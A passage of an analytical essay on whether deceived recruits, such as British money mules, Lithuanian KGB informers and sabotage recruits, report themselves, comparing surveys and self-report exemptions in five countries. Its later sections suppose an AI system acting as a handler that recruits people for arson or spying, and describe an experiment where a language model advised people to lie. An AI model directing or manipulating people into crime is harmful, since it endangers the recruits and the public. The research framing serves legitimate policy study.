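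She did translate things, including articles about finance research. She received payments of £50 to £60 and forwarded them once they added up to about £160. She later said that such small sums had made her feel relaxed because they seemed about right for the work.

On the sixth day she filled in the Ipsos survey. One question was whether she had moved money someone else had sent her through her own account in return for a payment. She recognised her job in this description and became nervous. She and her husband decided to get help, but she couldn't reach her bank that evening. The next morning she rang Citizens Advice, a charity, which couldn't help and suggested ACAS, a service that advises on problems at work. ACAS couldn't help either and sent her to Action Fraud, the national fraud helpline, since renamed Report Fraud. Action Fraud told her to call her bank and the police, and she did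 both. The people she had worked for were threatening her and demanding the rest of the money, and she blocked them on the bank's advice.

Linda's case is about as close as the public record gets to an experiment, albeit an accidental one, on how money mules react to learning the truth. She had suspected nothing, she found out from people who weren't accusing her of anything, and she tried to reach her bank the same evening. She needed four calls to get useful advice. Someone less determined, or without a husband to talk to, might have given up after the second.

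But the same questionnaire went to 98 other mules, and Jeffreson and colleagues don't describe anyone else reacting as Linda did. Most of the others had probably stopped moving money long before, since the questions covered five years. The published results also don't include how many of the 99 ever told a bank or the police. Linda's case meets the definition of a self-report, but she might not have come forward if Ipsos hadn't been studying mules.

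### The other eight

| Person | Recruited by | How the truth reached them | Who made contact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Fake translation job | Ipsos's survey | She did |
| Kathryn | Fake marketing job | She couldn't withdraw her money, and Action Fraud told her it was a scam | She did |
| Josh | Fake distribution job | No goods arrived, and his parents urged him to stop | He did |
| Leanne | Abusive partner | She saw the transfers on his laptop | She did, with her stepfather's help |
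| Andrea | Colleague | Her bank froze her account | Bank and police |
| Harry | Rapper's post on Snapchat | His bank closed his account | Bank |
| Rachel | Former colleague | Bank staff noticed that a name didn't match, but she never found out more | Bank staff, while she was there on other business |
| Claire | Friend | Not before the interview, if then | Nobody |
| Suzanne | Friend | Not before the interview, if then | Nobody |

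Josh's case is the clearest self-report. After a long period of unemployment, he took a job distributing a company's stock. Within 24 hours he had received money with instructions to send it abroad, but no stock came, and the company dodged his questions. He went to the post office anyway, but while filling in the transfer form he asked his parents for advice, and he left without sending the money. The handlers, who had a copy of his passport, reminded him that they knew where he lived. He called the police, who advised him to return the money. He had little to confess because he had received stolen money but never sent it abroad.

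Kathryn, by contrast, rang Action Fraud and the police because she was worried about her money, and nothing in her account suggests she thought she had laundered anyone else's. She had thought she was doing digital marketing, which meant buying products on a company's website with money the company had put into her cryptocurrency account. The company persuaded her to add her own money. When her bank warned her about the investment, she was confused because she thought of it as a job. Her handler put her in a WhatsApp group of supposed employees, who reassured her. She then borrowed £40,000 and couldn't get it back. The police declined to investigate because foreigners were involved.

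Leanne's partner told her to move some money for a £50 payment. When she cancelled a recurring transfer he had set up without telling her, he raped her. She later discovered from his laptop that the money was going to a gang, but she could do nothing about it until he left the door unlocked and she ran to her mother's house. Her report depended much more on this escape than on what she had learned about the gang.

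Andrea, a legal adviser, passed on £300,000 as a favour to a colleague and turned down the payment he offered. She suspected nothing until her bank froze her account. Harry gave a stranger access to a new bank account because of a post by a rapper he had followed for years. He saw money move in and out, received none of it, and began to feel something was wrong when the stranger blocked him. He had told nobody when the bank emailed to say it was closing the account.

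Claire kept £2,000 from each of two or three transfers of about £15,000. Suzanne kept £500 of a single £2,000 transfer, and in her interview she steered the conversation away from the details. Neither had any trouble afterwards. They may have understood what they had done only when a researcher described money muling to them in their interviews. The study doesn't report that either then went to the police.

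### Counting the nine

Four of the nine mules (44 percent) reported themselves. They make up 67 percent of the six who had clearly found out what they were involved in before their interviews (the other two were Andrea and Harry). Including Rachel, who suspected her former colleague but never became convinced, lowers the share to 57 percent.

Andrea and Harry learned the truth from their banks, when it was too late to report themselves. The other four all reported themselves, but that rate is probably inflated, because a mule who worked out the truth and kept quiet would be likely to ignore Ipsos's emails or tell an interviewer they had never suspected anything.

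A strict reading lowers the figure to one in six, because only Josh worked out without researchers' help that the job was crooked and told the police. Ipsos prompted Linda, Kathryn reported a fraud against herself, and Leanne was escaping a violent man. In any case, nine people are too few to establish a rate.

How these people were recruited seems to matter more than the totals. Linda, Kathryn, Josh and Harry worked for people they had met only online, and three of the four reported. The other five started with a friend, colleague or partner, and only Leanne reported. Across the whole survey, a friend, partner or relative had asked for 80 percent of the jobs, though the respondent knew some of these people only online. Someone the respondent didn't know, or had met only through an introduction, had asked for 10 percent. Reporting a stranger doesn't mean betraying anyone, whereas Rachel would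 have had to report a man she had worked with and trusted. Handlers who never meet their recruits may therefore lose some protection, although the Lublin recruits, who never met Andrii, show that distance alone doesn't make people talk.

### What led to a report

Josh, Linda and Leanne all had a relative with them, or on the phone, when they decided what to do. Another interviewee raised doubts with a partner, who suggested contacting the bank. Anna in Vilnius also went to her sister first. In *Insight into International Fraud*, a US Justice Department blog post, Blaesi-Freed (2021) suggests that people who realise they have become mules talk to a trusted friend or relative.

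Many mules have nobody likely to tell them to stop. Of the 99 mules in the survey, 58 percent had felt isolated or lonely in the past five years, compared with 47 percent of people who were willing to move money but hadn't. Loneliness may also make people easier to recruit.

Josh's doubts started when the job stopped matching its description. Others became suspicious when they weren't paid. One interviewee saw that there was nothing left for them in their bank account and concluded at once that it was a scam. People who aren't paid doubt the handler, but they don't reliably go to the authorities. Harry got nothing and kept quiet, as did the men who burned the warehouse in Leyton. Of the four who reported, only Kathryn had lost a large amount of her own money, and she had the most to gain from an investigation.

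Mules who become suspicious also won't report the work if they don't know it is a crime. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 2,233 people, only 18 percent recognised that three descriptions of money muling were all illegal. One described a woman who gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission, which 36 percent thought was legal and 37 percent thought was illegal. An arsonist knows that arson is a crime, but a mule can know exactly where the money came from, who sent it and who got it next, and still not know that there is anything to report.

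### What kept people quiet

Handlers pressured mules as soon as they hesitated. They sent one interviewee a photograph of the interviewee's passport and address, and told another that reporting concerns was endangering the handler's livelihood. A support worker said criminals stabbed a young man after his bank closed his account and he refused to do other work for them.

Threats don't always silence people. Linda and Josh both called the police while handlers were threatening them. The threats may have been why Josh called, because by then he had already refused to send the money. Threats probably work best on a mule who still hopes to get out quietly.

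Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed six other former mules for the anti-fraud company We Fight Fraud, and none of the six is described as turning himself in. Adam came closest. He lived in a caravan and wanted money to repair his car. A man on the phone took out a loan in Adam's name and moved the money elsewhere. When Adam disputed the payments with PayPal, the man phoned, accused him of treachery and reminded him that he knew where the caravan was. Like Kathryn, Adam had complained as a cheated customer, but the handler apparently learned of the complaint before it helped Adam.

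Shame kept Harry from telling anyone. Family can make this worse, as it did for Rich in the We Fight Fraud interviews. He lived with his father, who was beginning to notice that something was wrong, and hid letters from the bank under his bed. Josh's parents got him out of the post office, but Rich was too afraid of his father's reaction to let him help. Rich's friend Simon never opened his letters from Companies House, the company register where he had set up a fake firm for the launderers.

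Leanne told the researchers she might have contacted the police silently if she had known she could. A survey respondent wrote that anonymous reporting would help people who want to stop but fear blackmail or getting into trouble. The support organisations said most of their mule cases came from banks and the police, and few from mules who had sought them out.

In one of their cases, a mule learned the truth and carried on. A bank had referred a lonely victim of romance fraud, to whom the online relationship meant a great deal, to a support organisation. The bank warned the victim that they were becoming an accessory to crime, but they kept moving the money. The support organisation then had to withdraw, because it could help only victims and now regarded its client as an offender. Such a rule is understandable, but it takes away a mule's adviser when they most need someone to persuade them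 to go to the police.

### What reporting costs

The survey asked the 99 mules what had happened to them as a result. They could choose more than one answer.

| Consequence | Share of the 99 |
|---|---|
| Anxiety or guilt | 31% |
| Nothing | 30% |
| Had to pay back lost money | 19% |
| Bank account closed | 13% |
| Trouble opening a new account | 9% |
| Police spoke to them, without arrest or charge | 8% |
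| Arrested or charged | 3% |

At most 24 percent of the group gave any of the answers about closed accounts and the police. So most mules who say nothing can expect to get away with it, at least for some years.

Reporting seems to put a mule's bank account at greater risk than staying silent. After Linda rang her bank, it emailed her about possibly closing her account, which distressed her so much that she asked the bank to contact her only by phone. The bank also froze the account for a time, and she couldn't pay her bills. Kathryn got a marker from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service whose warnings make it hard to borrow or to get some jobs. She can't get a credit card, and she has to stay with her mortgage lender on worse terms because she wouldn't pass another lender's checks. She believes she would have been homeless if she hadn't already bought her home. The study doesn't establish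 whether the marker resulted from her own report, and her debts would have hurt her credit anyway. Still, her story is unlikely to encourage other mules to phone the bank.

For a mule who cares only about keeping the account, reporting makes sense if the bank is less likely to close it after a confession than to find out by itself. In the survey, 13 percent lost an account, so a mule would have to believe that banks close fewer than about one in eight accounts whose owners come forward. No bank publishes that figure. The two bankers Ipsos interviewed acknowledged that banks differ in how they respond. One said their bank contacts suspects before acting, while some of the interviewed mules had lost their accounts without explanation.

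Mules who are found out can lose their bank accounts. Kingston and colleagues analysed 72,000 known mule accounts with the credit-data company Experian and found that 15 percent of the mules, about 11,000 people, now have no active current account. One man with impaired cognitive skills moved £20,000 in four transfers and earned roughly £100 to £120. He lost the account he needed to receive his welfare benefits.

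Professionals told Ipsos that mules are reluctant to come forward because they fear that their account will be closed and that the police will treat them as offenders. Yet the same study recommends that campaigns concentrate on consequences like these, such as losing a bank account or being refused a mortgage. A police officer said that teenagers shrug at a criminal record but are horrified to hear that they won't be able to get the latest phone on credit. Such warnings are probably a good way to stop people from accepting an offer, but they also show someone who has already accepted what they could lose by calling the bank. The Ukrainian posters about prison have the same fault.

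Not all of the four regretted reporting. Leanne's bank refunded some of the stolen money and added protection to her account, and the police sent her on a fraud awareness course that she found valuable. According to the study, interviewees who contacted the police themselves found it helpful, but Andrea, whom the police contacted, was so frightened that she doesn't want to deal with them again.

### What the banks can see

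The two bankers said that unwitting mules usually answer their questions and send evidence, such as screenshots of chats with the handler. Those they presumed to be witting either didn't respond or kept changing their stories. This fits the idea that people who discover they have been deceived are willing to help, though answering a bank's questions isn't the same as turning oneself in. The bankers also can't know what a customer knew, so they may be partly inferring guilt from silence. Rich and Simon ignored their letters out of fear, and a bank would have classed both as witting.

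Bank records would be the best place to look for a real rate of self-reporting. According to *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, banks and payment firms used a shared register called the National Fraud Database to flag over 39,000 accounts as connected with mules in 2022. The review describes how firms find mules, including checks on new customers, monitoring of payments and sharing data with other banks, but does not mention customers who come forward. If banks recorded how each of those accounts came to light, they could at least count the self-reports.

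Such a count would still overstate the self-report rate, as police files do for saboteurs, because it would leave out the silent mules who never appear in the banks' files. The survey suggests that at most 24 percent of silent mules end up in those files. At that share, a true self-report rate of 10 percent would look like 32 percent.

Mules don't seem to report themselves to American police very often. The COPS Office, which supports local policing within the US Justice Department, wrote in 2021 that law enforcement often learns of mules when a business such as a bank notices something suspicious, or when a scam victim identifies the person they sent money to. The article was written to help police find mules, so it would probably have mentioned self-reports if they were common.

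Surveys of what people say they would do can't replace these records. Kingston and colleagues showed students a crime drama about muling, after which 80 percent said they would report an approach. But in a survey before the film, 95 percent had said they would refuse an offer from someone on social media, and in a mock recruitment exercise 20 out of 30 students handed over their details. The survey and the exercise may have involved different students, and classmates sent the mock messages, which would have made them more convincing. Even so, the gap between what students said and what they did is wide enough to cast doubt on the 80 percent.

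### Mules who got a letter

US agencies run regular campaigns in which they send suspected mules a letter explaining that the authorities believe they are helping a fraud, how the fraud works and what could happen if they continue. Officers often ask the recipient to sign it. The Justice Department counted about 2,000 letters in 2020, and Blaesi-Freed counted over 4,650 in 2021. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported more than 4,000 for the 2022 campaign. The Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* gives the most recent figure, about 2,970 for 2024. Prosecutors charged only just over 20 people in the 2024 campaign.

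The COPS Office claims that the "vast majority" of recipients stop moving money but gives no number, though one exists for an earlier round of visits. James Barnacle, then head of the FBI's money laundering unit, told a 2019 conference how agents had chosen whom to visit in that round, Bethencourt (2019) reported. They began with 6,000 suspects named in banks' reports and kept those whom at least five institutions had flagged. These people had moved $1.7 million each on average. Agents visited about 300 of them and asked them up to 40 questions about what they knew. The following year, 15 percent of those interviewed were still moving money.

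Up to 85 percent of some very busy mules stopped after the FBI visited them. Some may only have become better at hiding it, and others might have stopped anyway, because muling tends not to last. In the British survey, 36 percent of the jobs were one-off transfers, and all nine interviewees had finished within a month. A letter that arrives months later will therefore seem to have worked on everybody who had already quit.

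Only a randomised trial could separate the effect of warning letters from what mules would have done anyway, and the closest one tested people who had posted money to mail scams. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) reports that trial, which was done with the US Postal Inspection Service. Some households got an educational letter, some got a series of varied mailings encouraging them to be "fraud fighters", and a control group got only their returned envelope. Over the next four months, households that received the series were 22 percent less likely than the control group to fall for another scam. If warnings work about as well on mules, much of what the COPS Office credits to its letters would have happened without them. Mules may respond more strongly, though, because their letters mention prosecution.

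British police use a similar tool, the "cease and desist" notice, to tell first-time offenders to stop or risk prosecution. The officers Ipsos interviewed thought it worked well, but forces use it inconsistently and nobody has evaluated it. None of the nine mules had received one.

A mule who has been warned can no longer self-report, and can at most share what they know about the handler. The published results show only whether people stopped acting as mules.

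### Parcels instead of money

Some fraudsters use mules to post goods. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) examines operations that buy things with stolen credit cards and send them to the homes of people who think they have a job repacking parcels. These mules post the goods on, typically to Russia, according to a summary quoted by Schneier in *Analyzing Reshipping Mule Scams*. The work resembles the package jobs in the Baltic sabotage cases, and the mules know about as little about what they are carrying as the workers in those cases did.

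The operators promise up to $2,500 a month, but Krebs, a journalist who co-wrote the study, reports that they drop virtually all of their mules after about 30 days. Mules first suspect something on payday, according to *Job-seekers, beware reshipment work scams*, a warning on the consumer site Fraud.org. By then the operator has had a month of unpaid work from them. They may well have a grievance and an address to give the police, but the parcels have gone. Nobody has published how many of these mules report what they did.

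## Amnesties and exemptions: what happens when coming forward is safe

British money mules who call their bank may lose their account. In 2000 Lithuania offered much better terms to a more compromised group, people who had secretly worked with the KGB, the Soviet security service. If they confessed to a state commission within six months, the state would keep their confessions secret for 75 years. 1,589 people confessed. They had known for years whom they had served, so learning who directed them can't explain why they came forward that summer.

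### How many took the Lithuanian offer

The Baltic Times' *Amnesty period for ex-KGB agents running out* (2000) reported that collaborators who stayed silent or lied would have their names printed in the state's official gazette and face job restrictions for up to ten years. Those who confessed were promised secrecy, but the promise didn't cover presidents, members of parliament, judges or prosecutors, or candidates for those offices, so confessing more or less ruled out a political career.

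The final count of 1,589 comes from LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster. The number of collaborators is much less certain. In *KGB collaborators come out of the closet* (Tracevskis and Ross, 2000), Vytautas Damulis, who chaired the commission, estimated that there had been tens of thousands since 1940, many of whom had died or moved to Russia, and 4,000 to 5,000 counting from March 1990, when Lithuania declared independence. Six years later, Dalia Kuodytė, who chaired parliament's commission on the subject, estimated about 4,000 for the whole fifty-year occupation, according to *Amendments urge KGB collaborators to confess Soviet past* (Racas, 2006). Her figure came from official documents, which may not name every collaborator.

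| Number of collaborators | Basis | Share who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Damulis's lower figure, and Kuodytė's | 40% |
| 5,000 | Damulis's upper figure | 32% |
| 20,000 | An example of "tens of thousands" since 1940 | 8% |

The first two rows are the useful ones, because people who had died or left could hardly have registered with the commission. If one in ten of Damulis's 4,000 to 5,000 had also died or left by 2000, the share who registered rises to between 35 and 44 percent. It would fall if some of the 1,589 weren't collaborators, and Damulis said that some people who registered weren't sure whether they had collaborated. A fair estimate is that a third or slightly more came forward.

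Very few of the collaborators who did not confess faced the threatened punishment. Officials had to prove collaboration in court before publishing a name, and by 2006 they had declared only 53 people collaborators, about 2 percent of the 2,400 to 3,400 who had presumably kept quiet. The official files recorded 1,589 confessions and 53 exposures, so someone relying on them alone might have concluded that 97 percent of collaborators confess. Police files on saboteurs also overstate the share who confess, but by less.

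### Why so many waited until the last weeks

About 400 people had come forward by June, at least four months into the six-month period. The other 1,200 or so came forward at roughly six times that pace or faster. Algirdas Katkus, who headed parliament's security committee, compared them to students who leave everything until the day before the exam, and said there would be no extension.

Former informers had reason to wait, because a confession in August brought the same secrecy as one in February. In the meantime, they could see whether the secret files leaked or parliament changed its mind. The deadline was 5 August, and Tracevskis and Ross reported about 1,400 registrations shortly afterwards. The commission had been taking bookings by telephone and expected to be working through its backlog until November, which probably accounts for the remaining registrations.

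The timing of the confessions is better evidence about incentives than their total. In July 2000 the consequences of staying silent were about to change, but no one had learned anything new about the KGB. If people had come forward only to clear their consciences, they would have done so more steadily. But the chance of exposure was only 2 percent, so unless people greatly overestimated it, some must have had that motive.

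Today's recruits are in a worse position in some ways. The KGB no longer existed in 2000, so no handler could send a photograph of an informer's passport and address, and the informers had usually finished their work long before. Probably fewer than a third of today's recruits would come forward while their handlers are still writing to them. But many would have less to confess than an informer who had reported on neighbours for a decade.

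Kuodytė wanted to offer those who had stayed silent another chance in 2006. That may have been generous, but repeating an offer gives the next group a reason to wait.

The promise of secrecy was still an issue in Lithuanian politics in 2025, when a party in the ruling coalition proposed publishing the names of people who had confessed and held positions of influence. In LRT's *Why is Lithuania hiding names of its former KGB collaborators?* (2025), the law lecturer Elena Masnevaitė asked who would trust a state that promised secrecy to people who confessed and then decided the promise didn't matter. The same question applies to a courier deciding whether to confess to the police. The article also quotes the MP Arvydas Anušauskas, who said several thousand collaborators confessed in a similar process in Estonia, but it doesn't say how many collaborators there were in all.

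### Estonia's open door

Estonia's Internal Security Service, known as KAPO, sets no deadline for coming forward. In its review of 2018, KAPO asked all residents to disclose any cooperation or contact with foreign special services, explaining that cooperation often starts with a coincidence, a foolish decision or pressure. A page on how recruitment works ends with the street address of KAPO's headquarters. The invitation explicitly includes people who have already complied with a request, unlike Ukraine's chatbot campaign, which concentrates on people who have just received an offer.

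The director general wrote that "many people" had come to talk about their contacts and relieved themselves of a heavy burden, while others had failed to come forward and faced much more severe consequences. There is a figure only for the second group. Between 2008 and 2018, Estonian courts convicted six people of treason and 12 of working with Russian services in other ways. More people may have come forward than were convicted, but "contacts" can mean anything from ten years as an agent to five minutes of questions at the border, which is far more common. Ukrinform's *FSB regularly recruits Ukrainian refugees in Estonia* reports that refugees and residents also approached KAPO in 2022 and mostly described interrogations at checkpoints.

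KAPO makes its case by pointing to people who were caught. Aleksei Vasilev, a student who got four years, said the FSB had promised to take care of him and his family and then lost interest in him. Jevgeni Slavin got 20 months for a short collaboration that had done little damage, and KAPO pointed out that merely agreeing to cooperate in secret is a crime. State prosecutor Inna Ombler told BuzzFeed News in 2018 that arrest had come as a relief to several of the convicted, because it is hard to live with the growing fear of being caught. They still hadn't gone to KAPO, perhaps because they didn't believe the outcome would be any better. KAPO wrote only that a sentence and years in prison "need not be the only possible outcome", which hints at leniency without guaranteeing it.

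The review published in 2026 takes a harder tone. KAPO detected a record number of people acting for Russian intelligence in 2025, and describes social media campaigns that recruited "one-off" saboteurs, including minors. It advises anyone who gets an offer to damage or burn something to refuse and report it. The person it praises, a member of the volunteer Defence League in Narva, reported a suspicious Facebook message and was not turning themselves in. People who accept such offers face up to 15 years in prison and a bill for the damage, and those from outside the EU also risk expulsion.

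Stanislav Matlak, one of the people expelled, was a Ukrainian living in Estonia who bought anonymous SIM cards for the FSB and passed on the numbers. The FSB did not pay him. KAPO says he did it out of concern for relatives and property in Russia and the occupied parts of Ukraine, and had no moral objections. Even a full exemption in Estonia would not have protected his relatives.

### Lithuania's present exemption

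Lithuania has gone beyond inviting spies to come forward. *Ministry proposes tougher punishments for spies in Lithuania* (The Baltic Times, December 2021) described a plan to lengthen minimum sentences and exempt spies who confess before they are charged. The Seimas, Lithuania's parliament, adopted both measures on 24 May 2022. Under one government draft, a person who met the conditions "may be" released from liability, but the adopted text, Seimas' *Baudžiamojo kodekso 91, 118 ir 119 straipsnių pakeitimo įstatymas* (2022), requires that the person be released.

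The exemption appears in two articles of Lithuania's Criminal Code. Article 118 punishes helping another state or its organisation to act against Lithuania's constitutional order, sovereignty, territorial integrity, defence or economic power. Article 119 punishes spying. Under both, the recruit must confess before investigators formally name him a suspect and must cooperate actively in identifying the foreign state's representatives. Under Article 118 he must also help uncover what they are doing against Lithuania. He can use the exemption only once, and cannot use it at all if someone died or other grave consequences followed.

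The deadline is generous because it falls after the act, so someone who has photographed an airfield and sent the pictures can still be released. He can qualify even if the police already suspect him, as long as they haven't named him a suspect, so some people who use the exemption won't be self-reporters in the strict sense. But he can't know when the deadline will fall. Lithuania's former informers knew that their time ran out on 5 August and rushed to the commission in the final weeks, while a recruit in 2026 has no fixed date and can keep putting off the decision.

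For recruits like the London arsonists, whether a late confession is worthwhile depends on how likely they are to be caught. The exemption in Article 118 removes the sentence after a timely confession, so confessing is the better choice however small that likelihood is. According to the Lithuanian news site Alkas.lt, the rule's initiators proposed it because investigators need timely information about people linked to foreign services. Lithuania had convicted only eight people of spying by then.

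The Seimas's June 2024 amendment, *Baudžiamojo kodekso 114, 118, 119, 120 ir 121 straipsnių pakeitimo įstatymas* (2024), introduced longer sentences for people who help another state during an emergency or mobilisation and extended the exemption to them.

### The rules in five countries

The table compares Lithuania's rules with those of Estonia, Poland, Germany and Ukraine as of 2024. Governments are revising these laws quickly, so some details may have changed.

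| Country and provision | Deadline | What the person must disclose | Arson or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, Criminal Code, Articles 118 and 119 | Before being named a suspect | The offence, with help in identifying the foreign state's representatives | Only as help to a foreign state; arson is a separate offence |
| Lithuania, Article 39-1 | None; open to suspects | Own part, and crimes by members of the group | Yes, but release is discretionary |
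| Estonia, Code of Criminal Procedure, section 205 | None; open to suspects and accused | Facts that investigators could hardly have got otherwise | Yes, but release is discretionary |
| Poland, Criminal Code, Article 131 | While the offence is still an attempt or a preparation | All the essential circumstances | Not a completed attack |
| Germany, Criminal Code, sections 98 and 99 | While giving up is still voluntary | Everything the person knows | No, agent activity such as spying |
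| Germany, section 87 | In time to prevent the planned sabotage | Everything the person knows | Preparations, not the attack itself |
| Ukraine, Criminal Code, Article 111 | Before doing anything for the handler | The link and the task | Only if the person hasn't acted |
| Ukraine, Article 114 | In time to prevent harm to Ukraine | What the person has done | No, spying by non-citizens |

German courts can usually decide whether to reduce or waive the punishment, but they must waive it if the foreign power pressed the person into the work and he went to the authorities without delay. This is the only one of these rules that treats a recruit better for having been under pressure. It would have suited Laken Pavan, who said that the FSB had threatened to kill him, but his case went to the Polish courts.

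### A deceived recruit who has set one fire

Suppose a man burns a delivery van because someone on Telegram told him the owner cheats his workers. Nobody is hurt. A week later he reads about similar fires, recognises the handler's nickname and becomes sure he was working for Russia. The police don't know who he is.

In Lithuania the exemption in Article 118 would help him little. The article covers helping another state, and he probably didn't commit that offence because he didn't know a state was involved. He did commit arson, which the exemption doesn't cover. If prosecutors could show a terrorist aim, the fire would come under Article 250, also a separate offence, which Seimas' *Baudžiamojo kodekso 250, 251 ir 252 straipsnių pakeitimo įstatymas* (2022) amended. If the van burned down a building, the damage might count as a grave consequence. The exemption works much better for a courier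 like Anna in Vilnius, who had moved a bag and photographed its contents.

In Lithuania, an operative who turns himself in has his best chance of exemption under Article 39-1 of the Criminal Code. Under Seimas' *Baudžiamojo kodekso 24, 25, 32, 391, 2491, 2502, 2504, 2506 ir 2521* (2024), a person suspected of taking part in a group's crimes may be released from criminal liability if he confesses and actively helps to expose what its members did. Organisers, leaders and people who took part in an intentional killing are excluded. A group needs only two people with different roles who agree to commit one fairly serious crime, so a handler and an arsonist could be enough. But the operative would have to become a suspect first, with no guarantee of release.

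The Ukrainian rules would offer the least help to a recruit who has already burned a van. Article 111 releases a citizen from criminal liability if he has taken no action on the handler's task and voluntarily reports it. Article 113, on sabotage, has no such clause. The SBU's campaign doesn't mention the exemption, which would do little for him anyway, but a voluntary confession could still shorten his sentence.

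Polish courts must reduce the sentence of an offender who acted with others and tells investigators who they were and what happened, but he could not count on going free. In Germany, section 306e lets a court waive punishment for arson only if the arsonist puts the fire out before it does much damage. After that, if he helps to solve other serious crimes connected with his own, section 46b lets the court reduce his sentence, or waive it if he would otherwise have got no more than three years. In Estonia, a prosecutor could drop the case altogether if the offender's information was valuable enough.

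So the man could not be sure of immunity for the fire in any of the five countries. The law protects people best between accepting a task and carrying it out, and he learned the truth too late for that, as did the London arsonists and most of the Russians whom impostors deceived. Unlike deceived recruits, people who know from the start that they are working for Russia can choose a safe moment to report it, yet the deceived are the most likely to come forward when they learn who directs them.

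### Lithuania's sabotage bill

In February 2026 the Lithuanian government proposed rewriting Article 118. Its explanatory note, *Aiškinamasis raštas*, states that the article essentially can't be applied to most sabotage, because prosecutors must prove a specific link to helping a foreign state, while a saboteur can act either on a state's orders or independently.

The Lithuanian government's proposal, *Baudžiamojo kodekso 118 straipsnio pakeitimo ir kodekso papildymo 1221 ir 2507 straipsniais* (2026), would make it a crime to carry out a task for a foreign intelligence service, or for an organisation that a foreign state directly or indirectly controls, when the activity is directed against Lithuania. The sentence would be 5 to 15 years. The existing exemption would cover the new crime on the same conditions.

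The bill would also create a separate offence of sabotage, Article 122-1, for people who damage strategic infrastructure or disrupt a company important to national security in order to harm Lithuania's interests. The offence would carry two to eight years in prison, with no exemption. A recruit who wrecked a transformer for the GRU could therefore confess, be released from the charge of working for the GRU, and still be imprisoned for sabotage.

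Members of parliament approved the bill at its first reading by 101 votes to none, with one abstention (Perminas, 2026, *Lithuanian parliament debates criminalising involvement in hostile conflicts, sabotage*). At the end of November it was still before parliament. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian spy chief seeks tougher penalties for crimes serving hostile states* (2026) quotes Remigijus Bridikis, head of the State Security Department, as wanting to "raise the price" of taking part in such crimes. Higher sentences give a recruit a stronger reason to confess only if confessing spares him from them, as it would under the new intelligence offence. Under Article 122-1, the penalty for having taken part would rise whether or not he confessed, so a recruit with second thoughts might well say nothing.

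### If no state is behind the handler

All these provisions assume human sponsors, and most assume a foreign state. If a foreign intelligence service used an AI system as its handler, the recruit would still be helping a foreign state. But Article 118 requires active cooperation in identifying the state's "representatives", and he might never have dealt with one, since an AI system is hardly a representative in the ordinary sense of a person or body authorised to act for someone. The article doesn't expressly require the cooperation to succeed, though, so a court could accept his phone, the chat history and the wallet addresses. Anna had little more than the nickname Warrior2Alpha to offer.

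If the AI is acting on its own account or for a private individual, neither Article 118 nor its exemption applies. A recruit who filmed a port may then not have broken either of the two articles. An arsonist would be worse off, because arson is a crime even when no state is involved and he could not use the exemption. If the bill passes as drafted, someone who knowingly damages a power line to harm Lithuania would also be guilty of sabotage, whoever gave the order, and would have no exemption.

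Article 39-1 doesn't mention a foreign state, but it requires an organised group of two or more "persons", and a recruit and an AI system count as only one. He might qualify if he had brought in a friend to drive the car, or if a human had set up the system and agreed the crime with him. Presumably nobody intended a recruit who worked alone with an AI system to have a weaker claim to leniency than one who recruited a friend, even though he did less harm by not involving anyone else.

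The other codes would have similar gaps. Ukraine's Article 111 refers to a foreign state, a foreign organisation or their representatives, and section 87 of the German code to a government, association or institution abroad. A foreign company running the AI might fit either description, but a system that nobody controls would not. Poland's rule on reduced sentences applies to offenders who acted with other "persons" and reveal who they were. But Estonia's section 205 would probably work as it does now, because it depends on how much the suspect helped to establish the facts of an important crime, not on who ordered it.

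A recruit would have to decide without knowing which of these situations he was in. Even if he became certain that he was writing to a machine, he couldn't tell from the chat whether the FSB, a gang or nobody was running it, and in Lithuania his exemption could depend on the answer. An FSB handler could exploit this by claiming to be an AI that nobody controls, and a recruit who had read Article 118 would conclude that confessing wouldn't protect him. Lithuania's parliament is still considering the sabotage bill and could remove the problem by exempting recruits who come forward in time and hand over what they have, whoever gave the orders.

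## How people react on learning that the instructions come from an AI

No published study has counted how many people go to the authorities after learning that an AI has been directing them. Researchers have instead measured whether people obey a machine less than a person, whether a machine's wrongdoing makes them as angry as a person's does, and whether they will pay to flag an unethical instruction. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about recruits, because the volunteers had no crime to confess and generally knew from the start that an AI was or might be involved, whereas a recruit might find out after weeks of taking its money.

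A recruit who learns that his handler is an AI could obey it less, get angrier, or report it, and none of these has to lead to another. As far as anyone knows, neither the people who left Griķis in Latvia nor the unpaid arsonists in Leyton reported anyone to the police. An AI handler could lose half its recruits when they found out what it was without any of them calling the police.

### Whether people obey an AI less

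The most direct evidence that people are less willing to follow instructions from an AI comes from *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023). In four experiments with 1,701 participants in all, people consistently followed a supervisor's unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human, including in the last experiment, which had money at stake.

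The first experiment suggested that this was because participants saw the AI as having less of a mind. The researchers then varied how much of a mind two AI supervisors seemed to have, and did the same with two human supervisors in another experiment. If a supervisor's authority comes from seeming to have a mind, an AI handler that jokes and sympathises would lose less authority when found out than one that only sends orders. A recruit who learned that a machine had written flattery like Privet Bot's to Earl might feel foolish, or he might be too used to its company to care.

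When people obey an AI less than they would a person, they may be less worried about what it will think of them rather than opposed to its instructions. If so, they would ignore its good instructions as readily as its bad ones, and a recruit who quit for this reason would have no particular wish to tell the police.

Another large experiment found no difference. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Reporting a one was worth 50 pence and a six £3, though the researchers paid only a random tenth of participants. Participants could gain by lying without being caught. Some first read advice encouraging them to lie, written either by a person or by GPT-J, an open-source language model that the researchers had trained on advice by people.

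Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who got no advice averaged 3.99, so some were already lying. The average was 4.60 among those who read an AI's advice to lie and 4.59 among those who read a person's advice to lie. They knew only that the advice was equally likely to have come from an AI or a person, and when the researchers later asked them to guess which, 401 of 803 were right, about what chance would produce. Other participants, whom the researchers told that an AI had written the advice, averaged 4.62.

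The AI's advice raised reports by about 0.6, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and knowing that it came from an AI made almost no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of disclosure runs from −0.25 to +0.29, so disclosure could have cancelled up to two fifths of the advice's effect without the experiment detecting it.

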